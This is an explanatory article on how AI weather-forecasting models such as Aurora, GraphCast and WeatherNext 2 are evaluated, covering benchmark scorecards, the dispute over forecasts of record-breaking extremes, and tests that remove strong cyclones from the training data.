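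Users can switch off Aurora's LoRA correction, which lets them see the drawback of smoother forecasts in a single model. According to Microsoft's *Available Models*, the documentation for Aurora, forecasts with LoRA have the lowest squared error at long lead times but are slightly blurrier, while forecasts without it are more realistic but score slightly worse. Ranking the two settings by RMSE will therefore favor the blurrier one, even though a forecaster who wants to see how deep a storm might become may reasonably prefer the other. Any published score for Aurora should state which setting was used.

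Each version of Aurora also expects a particular starting dataset:

| Version | Starting data for which Microsoft recommends it |
|---|---|
| 0.25° pretrained | ERA5, or any dataset without a fine-tuned version |
| 0.25° fine-tuned | HRES-fc0 |
| 0.1° fine-tuned | HRES analysis |
| 0.4° air pollution | analysis from CAMS, the European atmosphere monitoring service |
| 0.25° wave | HRES-fc0 for the weather, ECMWF's wave analysis for the sea |

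HRES-fc0 and the HRES analysis are easy to confuse because both describe the atmosphere at the start of an HRES forecast, but Microsoft explains that the analysis includes an extra step that assimilates surface data. The 0.1° version of Aurora will probably still produce a sensible-looking forecast if started from HRES-fc0, but Microsoft warns that the quality may suffer significantly. An outside tester who made this mistake would wrongly attribute the resulting errors to Aurora. Testing the smallest published version could be similarly misleading, since Microsoft recommends it only for debugging.

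### The four tests

The Aurora paper counts targets, each of which is one combination of variable, height where relevant, and lead time, such as temperature at 850 hPa three days ahead. For each target, the researchers compared Aurora's average error with that of an operational forecast.

**Air quality.** Bodnar and colleagues scored Aurora and the CAMS forecast, which adds a computationally demanding chemistry model to the IFS, against the CAMS analysis for May to November 2022. Aurora matched or beat the CAMS forecast on 74 percent of targets. Aurora receives no data on emissions, yet it predicts pollutants that depend heavily on human activity, such as nitrogen dioxide, including their change between day and night. It must have learned the usual pattern of emissions from past analyses. If a large source suddenly closes, that change can reach the model only through the analysis that starts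 the forecast, and a test period without such a change would not show how well Aurora handles it.

**Ocean waves.** In ten-day forecasts for 2022, Aurora matched or beat ECMWF's wave model on 86 percent of targets. Both were scored against the analysis from ECMWF's wave system, which uses the same physics as the ECMWF forecast, and Aurora had been trained on earlier years of that analysis. Wave buoys would be a more independent check.

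The cyclone test compared Aurora's track forecasts with the official forecasts of seven centres, using the recorded position of each storm in 2022 and 2023 as the reference. Aurora had the lower error on all targets up to five days ahead. Because the reference is recorded storm positions instead of a gridded analysis, the test depends less on ECMWF's model. But a track contains only the storm's position, so a forecast can have the right track and the wrong wind speed.

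The high-resolution weather test compared Aurora with HRES on a 0.1° grid, about 11 km at the equator, using the HRES analysis as the reference. Aurora scored better on 92 percent of targets in ten-day forecasts. Its advantage was clearest after the first 12 hours.

Some pages give 94 percent for weather instead of 92, but the two figures come from comparisons with different models. Megan Stanley, one of the researchers, said in a talk about the work of Bodnar and colleagues that Aurora beat the learned model GraphCast on 94 percent of targets and the IFS on 92 percent. The press release for the published paper also gives 92 percent for ten-day weather forecasts. Either number is clearer when cited with the model Aurora was compared against.

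Part of Aurora's advantage at long lead times probably comes from using HRES as the baseline, because HRES does not smooth its forecasts. Comparing Aurora with the IFS ensemble mean would show how large that part is.

The researchers also compared Aurora with temperature and wind speed readings from weather stations, and it was generally more accurate than the traditional forecasts. This is stronger evidence of practical value than another good score against the HRES analysis, on which Aurora was trained. Smoothing can still improve Aurora's score in the station test, because that test also averages the errors.

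### What "better on 92 percent of targets" establishes

The figure shows that Aurora's advantage over HRES was broad, since a lucky result for one variable or lead time could not produce it. But it does not mean that Aurora made the better forecast on 92 days out of 100, because each target is an average over the whole test period, and a model can do better on average while doing worse on many individual days.

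The targets also overlap heavily. A forecast that places a ridge of high pressure correctly will do well on pressure, wind and temperature at several heights, and will probably do well again six hours later. According to *MAUSAM*, Aurora predicts 69 fields: four surface variables and five variables at each of 13 heights. With a lead time every six hours for ten days, a full scorecard would have 2,760 entries, all from the same set of forecasts. Treating them as independent trials would make the result look far more certain than it is. An evaluator can estimate the real uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole weeks of forecasts at random, recalculating the share each time and measuring how much it varies.

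Counting every field equally creates another problem, because 65 of those 69 fields are above the surface. A model that lost on every surface variable could still win 94 percent of the scorecard. Most people who use a forecast care about temperature and wind near the ground, so they need the surface scores reported separately.

A share of wins also doesn't measure how large the wins and losses are. Suppose a model has 1 percent less error than its rival on 92 targets and 20 percent more on the other 8. It wins 92 percent of the comparisons, yet its average error relative to the rival is 0.7 percent higher. Another model could have large wins and tiny losses. The table of percentage differences for each target is therefore more useful than the share of wins, and a weather service should look at the losses first. If most of them fall within the first 12 hours of the forecast, a service that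 issues warnings for the same evening has little reason to switch.

Average scores are least informative about rare events. For example, one model might have an RMSE of 1.9 degrees on ordinary days and 4 degrees on the most extreme 1 percent of days, while another has 2.0 and 3. The first model has the lower RMSE over the whole period, 1.93 degrees compared with 2.01, although its RMSE is a third larger on the days that matter most. Tests restricted to record heat, cold and wind need their own scores, because selecting cases by the weather that occurred introduces new biases.

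The main published example of extreme weather for Aurora is Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in early November 2023. Stanley said that Aurora predicted the storm's path correctly and was the only AI model to predict its maximum wind speed at landfall. This is encouraging for a deterministic model, since smoothing usually weakens such peaks. However, the comparison included only the AI models available at the time, and one storm cannot show how often Aurora misses a peak or predicts one that doesn't occur.

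### What outsiders have tested

The 74, 86, 92 and 100 percent figures all come from the team that built Aurora. *Nature*'s reviewers examined the methods, but peer reviewers do not normally rerun the model. The weights of the main versions are public, so other groups can rerun them.

*MAUSAM*, one outside assessment, tests forecasts mainly against observations. It used the 0.25° version of Aurora to keep it comparable with the other models, so its results do not check the 92 percent claim, which applies to the 0.1° version. The results also do not show how well Aurora predicts monsoon rain, because the original model does not output rainfall.

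Other researchers have used Aurora as a component. *Xaurora* describes a generative version, with small changes to the network that let it turn noise into a plausible next state. The new parameters start at values that leave Aurora's behaviour unchanged before training. This suggests that Aurora's internal representation is useful for more than deterministic forecasts, but it does not independently verify the original scores.

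### Aurora 1.5

Microsoft's weather division has extended the model. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Aurora 1.5* adds 22 surface variables, including rain, cloud cover and solar radiation, to the original four. It also makes hourly forecasts and can produce an ensemble.

The developers built the ensemble by fine-tuning Aurora in stages. They first added the variables and the hourly steps. They then added random noise inside the network to make the members differ, as in WeatherNext 2, and optimised the results for probabilistic quality. Finally, they trained the model on its own multi-step forecasts, using HRES analyses from 2018 to 2023.

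Microsoft reports that the Aurora 1.5 ensemble has a lower probabilistic error than the IFS ensemble on 88.9 percent of targets, which Microsoft specifies as covering days 1 to 10. This time the rival is the same type of forecast, but the limits of counting wins still apply, and the announcement leaves several questions open:

- It gives neither the reference nor the test period for this comparison. If the reference was the HRES analysis, Aurora 1.5 had the advantage of training on it.
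- The rival appears to be the raw IFS ensemble, so narrow wins might disappear against a post-processed version.
- The comparison covers pressure patterns, temperature and humidity aloft, plus five surface variables. At least 17 of the 22 new variables are therefore outside the headline figure.
- Microsoft shows maps of the ensemble's spread but gives no spread-skill ratio in the announcement.

Microsoft tested the new version of Aurora on all tropical cyclones of 2024 and 2025, which fall after the last stage of training. By day 5, the ensemble's median track had about one-third less error than the original Aurora's. Because this compares two versions of Aurora, it doesn't show how the new one compares with a forecasting centre. The one-third figure is also the best of several results, since the median had less error than tracks extracted in other ways. Microsoft gives a reduction of 16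 percent elsewhere. Readers need to know the lead time and type of track behind either figure before comparing it with other results.

Microsoft illustrates the ensemble with Hurricane Helene in September 2024, when its tracks enclosed the storm's actual path. An ensemble can do this simply by being wide. If a 50-member ensemble is well calibrated, the outcome for a single quantity, such as the storm's longitude on day 3, should fall outside the ensemble's range in 2 cases out of 51, or about 4 percent. Two full seasons of storms can begin to show whether the ensemble meets that rate, but one storm cannot.

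These claims come only from Microsoft. The technical report, *Aurora 1.5* (Weyn, Ni and colleagues, 2026), has eleven authors, five of whom also wrote the original Aurora paper. The announcement mentions that an independent company ranked Microsoft Weather the most accurate global provider from 2022 to 2024, but that ranking concerns an earlier consumer service. It also quotes a Met Office scientist and an energy company, but neither reports a test result. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Aurora 1.5*, lists the model as "Preview".

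Microsoft says that foundation models should complement physics-based models, not replace them, and advises validating Aurora for the specific use before relying on it for consequential decisions. Outsiders can do this because the code and weights of Aurora 1.5 are public. They should test it on forecasts for dates after 2023, since the last stage of training used analyses through that year. For rain and solar radiation, they should check the spread-skill ratio before ranking models, because an energy company that buys reserve power according to the ensemble's spread will lose money if that spread is too small.

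## Testing forecasts of record heat, cold and wind

Record-breaking weather is too rare to affect an average score much. In 2020, only about one land temperature value in 1,100 was higher than every ERA5 value for the same place and month from 1979 to 2017.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues scored forecasts of record heat, cold and wind separately in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, a peer-reviewed paper published in *Science Advances* in April 2026. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi had mostly beaten the physics-based model HRES on ordinary weather, but HRES beat all three on records. The researchers concluded that learned models have trouble forecasting extremes beyond those in their training data. Wessel and colleagues and Van Velthoven and colleagues dispute that conclusion in two preprints from October 2026. They argue that much of the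 result comes from the design of the test, and they report that newer learned models, which produce ensembles, often beat the IFS ensemble on record heat.

### What counted as a record

For every land grid cell and calendar month, Zhang and colleagues found the highest temperature in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, using values at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC. Any higher value in the same month of 2018 or 2020 counted as a heat record. They defined cold records by the lowest temperature and wind records by the highest wind speed 10 m above the ground. If the old July maximum at a place was 38 °C, a reading of 38.5 °C was a record, and so was 38.2 °C the next day. The researchers kept the old maximum fixed because records set after training ends do not change a trained model.

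The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, each for one grid cell at one time. The paper's confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat these records as independent, although many belong to the same heatwave. As a partial check, the researchers kept only the largest record per month at each grid point, and HRES still had the lower error at almost all lead times.

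The forecast hours tested affect which regions the test covers. The main test scored forecasts only at 00 and 12 UTC, but a heat record had to beat the maximum from all four times (00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC). A place could therefore rarely set one unless 00 or 12 UTC fell in the hot part of its day. This probably explains why South America, Southeast Asia and Australia had few or no records in the main test. A further test at 06 and 18 UTC added records there and gave the same ranking. Wessel and colleagues instead compare each value with past values for the same hour, so their records include unusually warm nights.

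### Larger errors and missed records

The main test scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three learned models had lower wind errors. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had the lowest RMSE for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in short forecasts and shrank after five days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018, though they had no FuXi forecasts for that year. The pattern also held across seasons and climate zones, and when they used a 31-day moving window instead of the calendar month.

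In two-day forecasts, the learned models' errors grew almost in a straight line with the record margin, the amount by which a value beat the old record. Most of the growth was bias: the forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and HRES underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. An earlier preprint of the study, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), had described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat too.

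The learned models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about as many as HRES-fc0 contained. The learned models had low recall, which is the share of actual records that a model forecast. Evaluators also measure precision, the share of forecast records that actually occurred.

An evaluator can raise the recall of a model that underpredicts extremes by shifting all its forecasts towards the extreme, though this lowers its precision somewhat. Zhang and colleagues tried shifts of up to 1.5 standard deviations in either direction. At equal recall, HRES still had higher precision than each of the learned models. The learned models also tended to make errors on the same events, so if GraphCast and FuXi both forecast that no record will fall, a forecaster should not treat the two forecasts as independent evidence.

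To explain the result, the researchers wrote that purely data-driven models essentially interpolate between the weather patterns they trained on, while physical equations continue to apply beyond past extremes. They took the near-linear growth in bias as a sign of an implicit cap near the most extreme training value, and expected learned ensembles to have the same problem. Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, reports that Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher at Uppsala University who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that the three learned models belong to an "older generation".

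A local record is also an imperfect test of extrapolation because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, it may resemble weather elsewhere in a global model's training data. The GraphCast version used for the 2020 forecasts was trained on data through 2019, so some of the 2020 "records" may have had precedents in that data.

### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In June 2021, a heatwave in the north-western United States and western Canada broke local temperature records by up to 5 °C, according to Tandon. In *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024) compared forecasts of the heatwave that started on successive days. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather slightly underestimated the temperature anomaly until the heatwave began, and HRES underestimated it less. FourCastNet, an early learned model, strongly underestimated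 it in forecasts started before 24 June.

These results fit the general pattern, but two of the learned models came close to the actual anomaly, which is hard to reconcile with a strict cap at the old records. Pangu-Weather's forecasts from 20 and 21 June were notably warmer than those from HRES. The comparison used ERA5 as the reference for the learned models and HRES-fc0 for HRES, so part of the small difference between them may come from the references.

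*Turning Up the Heat* (2025) examines GraphCast and Pangu-Weather forecasts of this and other heatwaves in the United States. Both models consistently forecast temperatures that were too low during summer heatwaves, including those from the years they had trained on. Forecasting an event in the training data does not require extrapolation, so something else must contribute to the bias.

### Why a perfect mean forecast falls short

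Part of the explanation is statistical. A model trained on squared error predicts the conditional mean, and even a perfect forecast of that mean is too low, on average, on days that turn out to be extreme.

Suppose each day's temperature anomaly is the sum of two independent parts, both normally distributed around zero. The predictable part has a standard deviation of 4 K and the unpredictable part one of 1.5 K. An ideal mean forecast equals the predictable part. On days when the actual anomaly is y, the average forecast is

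y × 4² / (4² + 1.5²) = 0.877 y

The forecast therefore averages 8.8 K when 10 K occurs and 12.3 K when 14 K occurs. The shortfall grows linearly from 1.2 K to 1.7 K, even though the forecast is the best possible one and has no upper limit. This happens because the unpredictable part of the anomaly is usually well above zero on days that reach 14 K. If an evaluator instead selects the days on which the *forecast* was 10 K, the actual anomaly averages exactly 10 K.

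An ideal mean forecast also predicts too few extremes. In this example, it exceeds 10 K about a third less often than the actual anomaly does, and 14 K less than half as often. Even a flawless model of this type would therefore show, to some degree, the growing shortfall and the missing records that Zhang and colleagues took as signs of poor extrapolation.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove the general result. If μ is the ideal mean forecast, Z the outcome and u a threshold that Z may or may not exceed, then

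E[μ − Z | Z > u] < 0

For a given forecast situation, raising u never reduces the shortfall. The proof gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so it does not show how much of the measured bias comes from selection. A real difficulty with extrapolation could also add to the bias.

Selection also does not explain why HRES did so much better. Suppose a single unsmoothed run adds a random departure, with a standard deviation of 1.5 K, to the predictable part. That departure is unrelated to the one that actually occurs, so the run also averages 8.8 K on 10 K days. Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80 percent of record-heat cases in 2022 and attributed this to the smoothing in the mean. In the idealised example, however, a single run would be no more likely to be above the ensemble mean than below it. HRES must have differed from the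 ensemble members in some other way, and its higher resolution is one possible explanation.

The mixed references probably favoured HRES somewhat in the 2020 test. The test used ERA5 to identify records, so it was more likely to include cases where ERA5 was slightly too warm. That excess counted as error for the learned models, which were scored against ERA5, but not for HRES. Zhang and colleagues noticed that HRES-fc0 was slightly less extreme than ERA5 on these records and suggested selection bias as a possible reason.

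### Why scoring only actual records rewards exaggeration

A forecaster who knows that only days with actual records will be scored can improve the score by exaggerating, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In the same example, multiplying every ideal forecast by 1.14 removes the average shortfall at both 10 K and 14 K and lowers the RMSE on 10 K days from 1.9 K to 1.6 K. But the RMSE over all days rises from 1.5 K to 1.6 K, and forecasts above 10 K become almost 50 percent more common than actual anomalies above 10 K. A test restricted to actual records doesn't count the extra false alarms.

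Zhang and colleagues discuss the dilemma and say that RMSE on records should not be the only criterion. They also report errors over all weather, along with precision and recall, which count false alarms. When they compared HRES and the operational version of GraphCast only on cases where both had forecast a record, HRES was again more accurate. Selecting cases by forecast avoids rewarding exaggerated forecasts, but it also leaves out every record that either model missed.

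*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), another October preprint, compares the models under a common design. It found that HRES forecasts records much more often than the learned models do. HRES usually does better when the evaluation covers only extremes that occurred, while the learned models usually do better when false alarms are weighted more heavily than misses. The paper concludes that all the models contain similar information about extremes and differ mainly in calibration.

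*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi after converting each forecast into probabilities by the same statistical method. The learned models often contained more information about extremes than HRES did. But as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, the method fits the conversion to the same data that it scores, so a weather service might not achieve the same gains when forecasting future records.

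### Rescoring the 2020 forecasts

Van Velthoven and colleagues also re-examined the deterministic forecasts for 2020. They used a coarser 1.5° grid and took the old records from 1979–2019, so this was not an exact repeat of the original test. They separated two choices that evaluators often make together: which dataset decides that a record fell, and which one measures the error. The table gives the RMSE of 48-hour forecasts on the records that ERA5 identified:

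| Record type and error reference | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (K), ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (K), HRES-fc0 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Cold (K), ERA5 | 2.51 | 2.00 | 2.26 | 1.91 |
| Cold (K), HRES-fc0 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 1.70 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s), ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s), HRES-fc0 | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

For heat and cold, all three learned models have smaller errors than HRES when the forecasts are scored against ERA5, but larger errors when they are scored against HRES-fc0. The forecasts and selected cases are the same in both comparisons. When each model is scored against its own reference, as in the original main test, HRES has an error of 0.87 K on heat records, compared with 1.42 to 1.48 K for the learned models. Much of that lead comes from the difference in references. The reversal for heat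 remains in cases where both HRES and a learned model forecast a record, so selecting cases by outcome cannot be the whole cause.

HRES's advantage on wind is more robust. At lead times of two, five and ten days, HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records, regardless of which dataset was used to select the cases and which to measure the error. But at 48 hours it forecast 4,438 wind records, compared with 1,096 to 1,344 for the learned models and 2,676 in ERA5. With ERA5 as the reference, HRES caught 43 percent of wind records, and 25 percent of the records it forecast occurred. FuXi caught 24 percent, and 70 percent of the records it forecast occurred. A service that fears missing windstorms might prefer HRES, while one that must act on every alarm might prefer FuXi. When HRES and a learned model both forecast a wind record, the learned model had the lower error against ERA5.

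FuXi's counts also show how much smoothing can increase with lead time. The model forecast 1,096 wind records at two days but 38 at ten days, and 694 cold records at two days but 19 at ten. The absence of a record in a ten-day FuXi forecast is therefore very little evidence that none will occur.

Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather using a single reference, HRES-fc0, both to select the records and to measure the errors. HRES still had smaller errors. It may have benefited from being scored against its own analysis. But operational GraphCast should also have had an advantage, because its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0 data for 2016–2021, which includes the test year, 2020. Its errors on the 2020 records are a weakness, but a failure to extrapolate beyond its training data cannot fully explain them.

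### Scores that count both misses and false alarms

An ensemble can give a record a meaningful probability even when its average stays below the old maximum, which avoids the central problem with mean forecasts. Evaluating an ensemble requires scores that include the days when no record was set.

The Brier score for one case is

BS = (p − o)²

The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability of a record, and o is 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. Suppose the old record is 40 °C and the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 41 °C and a standard deviation of 1 °C. The probability of a record is then 84 percent. The Brier score is 0.03 if a record occurs and 0.71 if it does not.

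The Brier score ignores how far the temperature goes above the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS includes that information:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, y is the outcome and t is the old record. The term 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 when the outcome is no higher than z and 0 otherwise. This version of the CRPS covers only temperatures above t, instead of all temperatures. If t is 40 °C, evaluators can get the same score by raising every forecast and observed value below 40 °C to 40 °C and then computing the ordinary CRPS.

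| Actual temperature | Brier score | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 38 °C | 0.71 | 0.60 K |
| 41 °C | 0.03 | 0.23 K |
| 43 °C | 0.03 | 1.45 K |

The first row is the false alarm that a test restricted to actual records would omit. Its score would be the same for any temperature up to 40 °C. The last row shows the penalty for forecasting a record but underestimating its size. Both scores are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities. They stay proper here because the evaluator sets the threshold from past data, before seeing the outcome.

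The occurrence ratio shows whether a model forecasts records at the right overall rate. If a model gives each of 1,000 cases a 2 percent chance of a record, the expected total is 20. If 25 occur, the ratio of forecast to observed records is 0.8, so the model forecast too few. Van Velthoven and colleagues define the ratio this way, but Wessel and colleagues divide observed by forecast, so a value above 1 means too many forecast records in the first preprint and too few in the second. All ratios below are forecast divided by observed. The ratio can also be near 1 because errors cancel, for example when a model forecasts too many records in Africa and too few in Asia.

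### Learned ensembles and record heat

Wessel and colleagues compared WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen with the IFS ensemble on forecasts of land temperatures in 2022. The table gives results measured against HRES-fc0, and includes EMOS, the statistically corrected IFS ensemble. The first two columns are for 72-hour forecasts, and the last gives the range over lead times from 12 to 120 hours.

| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score for heat records over raw IFS | Forecast records ÷ observed records | Observed records above every member |
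|---|---|---|---|
| Raw IFS ensemble | — | 0.68 | 39–45% |
| EMOS | 14% | 1.39 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 1.05 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 1.03 | 9–17% |

WeatherNext 2's threshold-weighted CRPS was also 22 to 24 percent lower than the raw IFS ensemble's, so it was better at predicting how large the extremes would be as well as whether they would occur.

The last column shows that in about four out of ten cases of record heat, no member of the raw IFS ensemble was hot enough. But that column counts only actual records, so a method can do well on it by forecasting too many. EMOS does as well there as WeatherNext 2 while forecasting 39 percent too many records. WeatherNext 2 also has more members than the IFS ensemble, which gives it more chances to include an extreme value. The Brier score is better evidence because it penalizes false alarms and, in the version used here,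 corrects for ensemble size.

The July 2022 heatwave in Europe illustrates these differences. For midday on 19 July in London, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. As the day approached, the IFS members clustered below the temperature that occurred, and at 36 and 12 hours ahead every one of them was too cool. WeatherGen in particular still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value. In Brussels, however, the learned models' forecasts were at first too warm.

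The advantage over the IFS ensemble also varied by region. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by about 31 percent in Asia but by only 9 to 12 percent in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. WeatherGen's gain in those two regions was just 1 to 2 percent. One year contains few major heatwaves in any one region, so these figures could differ considerably in another year.

At weather stations, WeatherNext 2's improvement in the Brier score for records rose from 10 percent at 72 hours to 19 percent at 84 hours, while WeatherGen's rose from 7 to 16 percent. Between 50 and 52 percent of station records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the IFS ensemble. The forecasts came from the nearest grid cell, which cannot reproduce every local peak, so a forecaster should not treat the hottest member of any raw ensemble as an upper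 limit for a particular town.

Against ERA5, most of the learned models' lead disappeared, as the section on reference data explained.

### How the ensembles do beyond the old record

Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether learned ensembles keep their advantage when records fall by a wide margin. They tested WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They also raised the threshold in steps:

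u(k) = r + k s

Here r is the ERA5 record for 1979–2021, and s is the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum. At a place with a July record of 40 °C and s = 1.5 K, the threshold is 40 °C for k = 0 and 43 °C for k = 2. For cold, the thresholds go down from the record low.

With the threshold set at the old record (k = 0) and ERA5 as the reference, all four learned ensembles beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold at every lead time. Their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34 percent lower for heat and 34 to 41 percent lower for cold in 48-hour forecasts. By day 10, it was 2 to 10 percent lower for heat and 9 to 17 percent lower for cold.

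Three ensembles improved on the IFS ensemble's 48-hour wind score by 16 to 19 percent, but GenCast-mini's score was 29 percent worse. At higher thresholds and longer lead times, only ArchesWeatherGen remained consistently better than the IFS ensemble. For the most extreme winds at ten days, WeatherNext 2 forecast more than five times as many cases as occurred.

For heat, the learned models' advantage grew with the threshold. At k = 2, their 48-hour scores were 55 to 62 percent better than the IFS ensemble's. This is limited evidence against a cap, because only 28 combinations of grid cell and time passed this threshold, and some may belong to the same heatwave. The score also uses all the cases without such a record, so it can be statistically stable while containing little information about the most extreme events.

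The researchers therefore separated the contribution of actual records from that of all other cases. About 99 percent of WeatherNext 2's 48-hour gain for heat at the old record came from cases where no record was broken. The model gave less probability than the IFS ensemble to records that did not occur, but its threshold-weighted score on actual records was almost the same. Its ordinary CRPS was 3 percent worse than the IFS ensemble's on those records and 18 percent worse on the 28 most extreme cases. The other three learned ensembles did better than the IFS ensemble on both groups at k = 0, and 54 to 58 percent of their gains came from cases without a record.

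Fewer false alarms are valuable, since people may stop responding to warnings that are often wrong, but they do not show that a model can forecast unprecedented heat. The occurrence ratios at k = 2 explain part of the gain. The IFS ensemble forecast these extremes 8.3 times as often as they occurred, while WeatherNext 2 forecast them only 0.68 times as often. The thresholds came from ERA5, which has a different climate from the IFS ensemble, and the researchers say this mismatch may explain part of the growing advantage. It may also help explain why the ensemble forecasts too few records in the other preprint, which used a finer grid, less extreme thresholds, and HRES-fc0 to decide whether a record was broken.

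The cold records provide better evidence of skill on the extremes themselves. Across the 203 cases at k = 2, WeatherNext 2's average threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.38 K, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 K. With HRES-fc0 as the reference, WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead on cold at every threshold and lead time. For heat, the three ERA5-trained ensembles generally did worse than the IFS ensemble at the old record and better at higher thresholds.

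### What is still in dispute

Neither group of critics claims to have shown that learned models extrapolate well. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. They say only that such limits do not currently make the learned ensembles' probabilities for record heat worse than the IFS ensemble's. Their test covers one variable in one year. Van Velthoven and colleagues also test wind and cold, but for only one year and on a coarse grid.

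Zhang and colleagues showed that particular deterministic models underestimate records and forecast too few of them, which matters to anyone who reads such a model's output as a single likely outcome. They did not separate the error caused by poor extrapolation from the effects of averaging, selection and mixed references. Their most robust result is that HRES has smaller errors on observed wind records, because that result holds under both references.

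In a presentation on 7 May 2026, the original team, Zhang and colleagues, said they were now testing learned ensembles themselves. In June they told Dumé (2026), for the article *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*, that they suspected learned ensembles would have similar limits. Neither the finished study nor a reply to the October preprints appears to be public yet.

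## Testing a model on events missing from its training data

Local records, such as those in the study by Zhang and colleagues, are a weak test of how a model trained on the whole globe handles unfamiliar weather. An afternoon of 38 °C would break the record in Edinburgh but is ordinary summer weather in Baghdad. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) makes this point with the April 2024 rain in Dubai, which far exceeded anything in the training data for that region but had precedents in other regions.

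Weather can also be unfamiliar when no single variable is at a record. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that humidity and southerly wind in the lower atmosphere in Dubai were each within their past range, but together they carried more moisture north than at any time in the region's training data. Evaluators can't easily check for such combinations, because a global state contains millions of values.

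Researchers use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Novelty of this sort comes in three kinds, and each needs its own test:

- The event is stronger than every similar event in the training data, anywhere in the world.
- The event is new to its region, but the training data contain equally strong examples from other regions.
- The climate has shifted, so even ordinary storms develop over warmer seas and with less sea ice than in the training period.

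"Similar" here means driven by the same physical process. A North Atlantic winter storm can have as low a pressure as a strong hurricane, but its energy comes from the contrast between warm and cold air, while a hurricane's comes mainly from condensing water vapour.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

Evaluators don't have to wait for an unprecedented storm. They can remove strong storms from the training data, retrain the model and test it on storms of the kind they removed. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with NVIDIA's FourCastNet. They measured a cyclone's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure and prepared five training sets from ERA5 for 1979–2015:

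| Training set | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| noTC | Global snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Rand | The same number of snapshots, chosen at random from those without such low pressure |
| noWP | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| noNA | Snapshots with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

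The 988 hPa limit removes nearly all cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. The researchers trained five networks on each set, 25 in total, each starting from different random weights. They could not fine-tune an existing FourCastNet because it had already learned from the strong storms.

They then tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They called these storms Category 5, although ERA5 underestimates the strength of cyclones and more than 20 storms actually reached that category. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting states. One round of forecasts started a day before the storm reached 988 hPa and another started a day after.

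The Full and Rand networks forecast the falling pressure fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The noTC networks deepened the storms for about a day, but the deepening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. They weakened storms that were already below 988 hPa when the forecast started. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all 255 forecasts from the Full networks and from the Rand networks fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every noTC forecast first weakened Lee and then kept it above 980 hPa for five days. Across all the storms, a few noTC forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the runs had become numerically unstable.

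The usual scores did not reveal this failure. The Full, Rand and noTC networks had similar RMSE and anomaly correlation, globally and in the tropics. They also did about equally well on cyclone tracks and on the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. A weather service that checked only those results would have approved a model that forecast a Category 5 hurricane as a Category 3.

Removing strong storms from a single ocean basin harmed the forecasts much less. The noWP and noNA networks predicted intensification for every test storm in the basin whose strong storms they had not seen, and many of their forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, noWP did about as well as Full. The researchers suggest that the remaining gap may come from training on fewer strong storms. That is plausible for the western Pacific, which accounts for about half of the data removed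 for noTC, but less so for the North Atlantic, which accounts for only 9 percent. Some of what FourCastNet learns about strong storms may be tied to their location.

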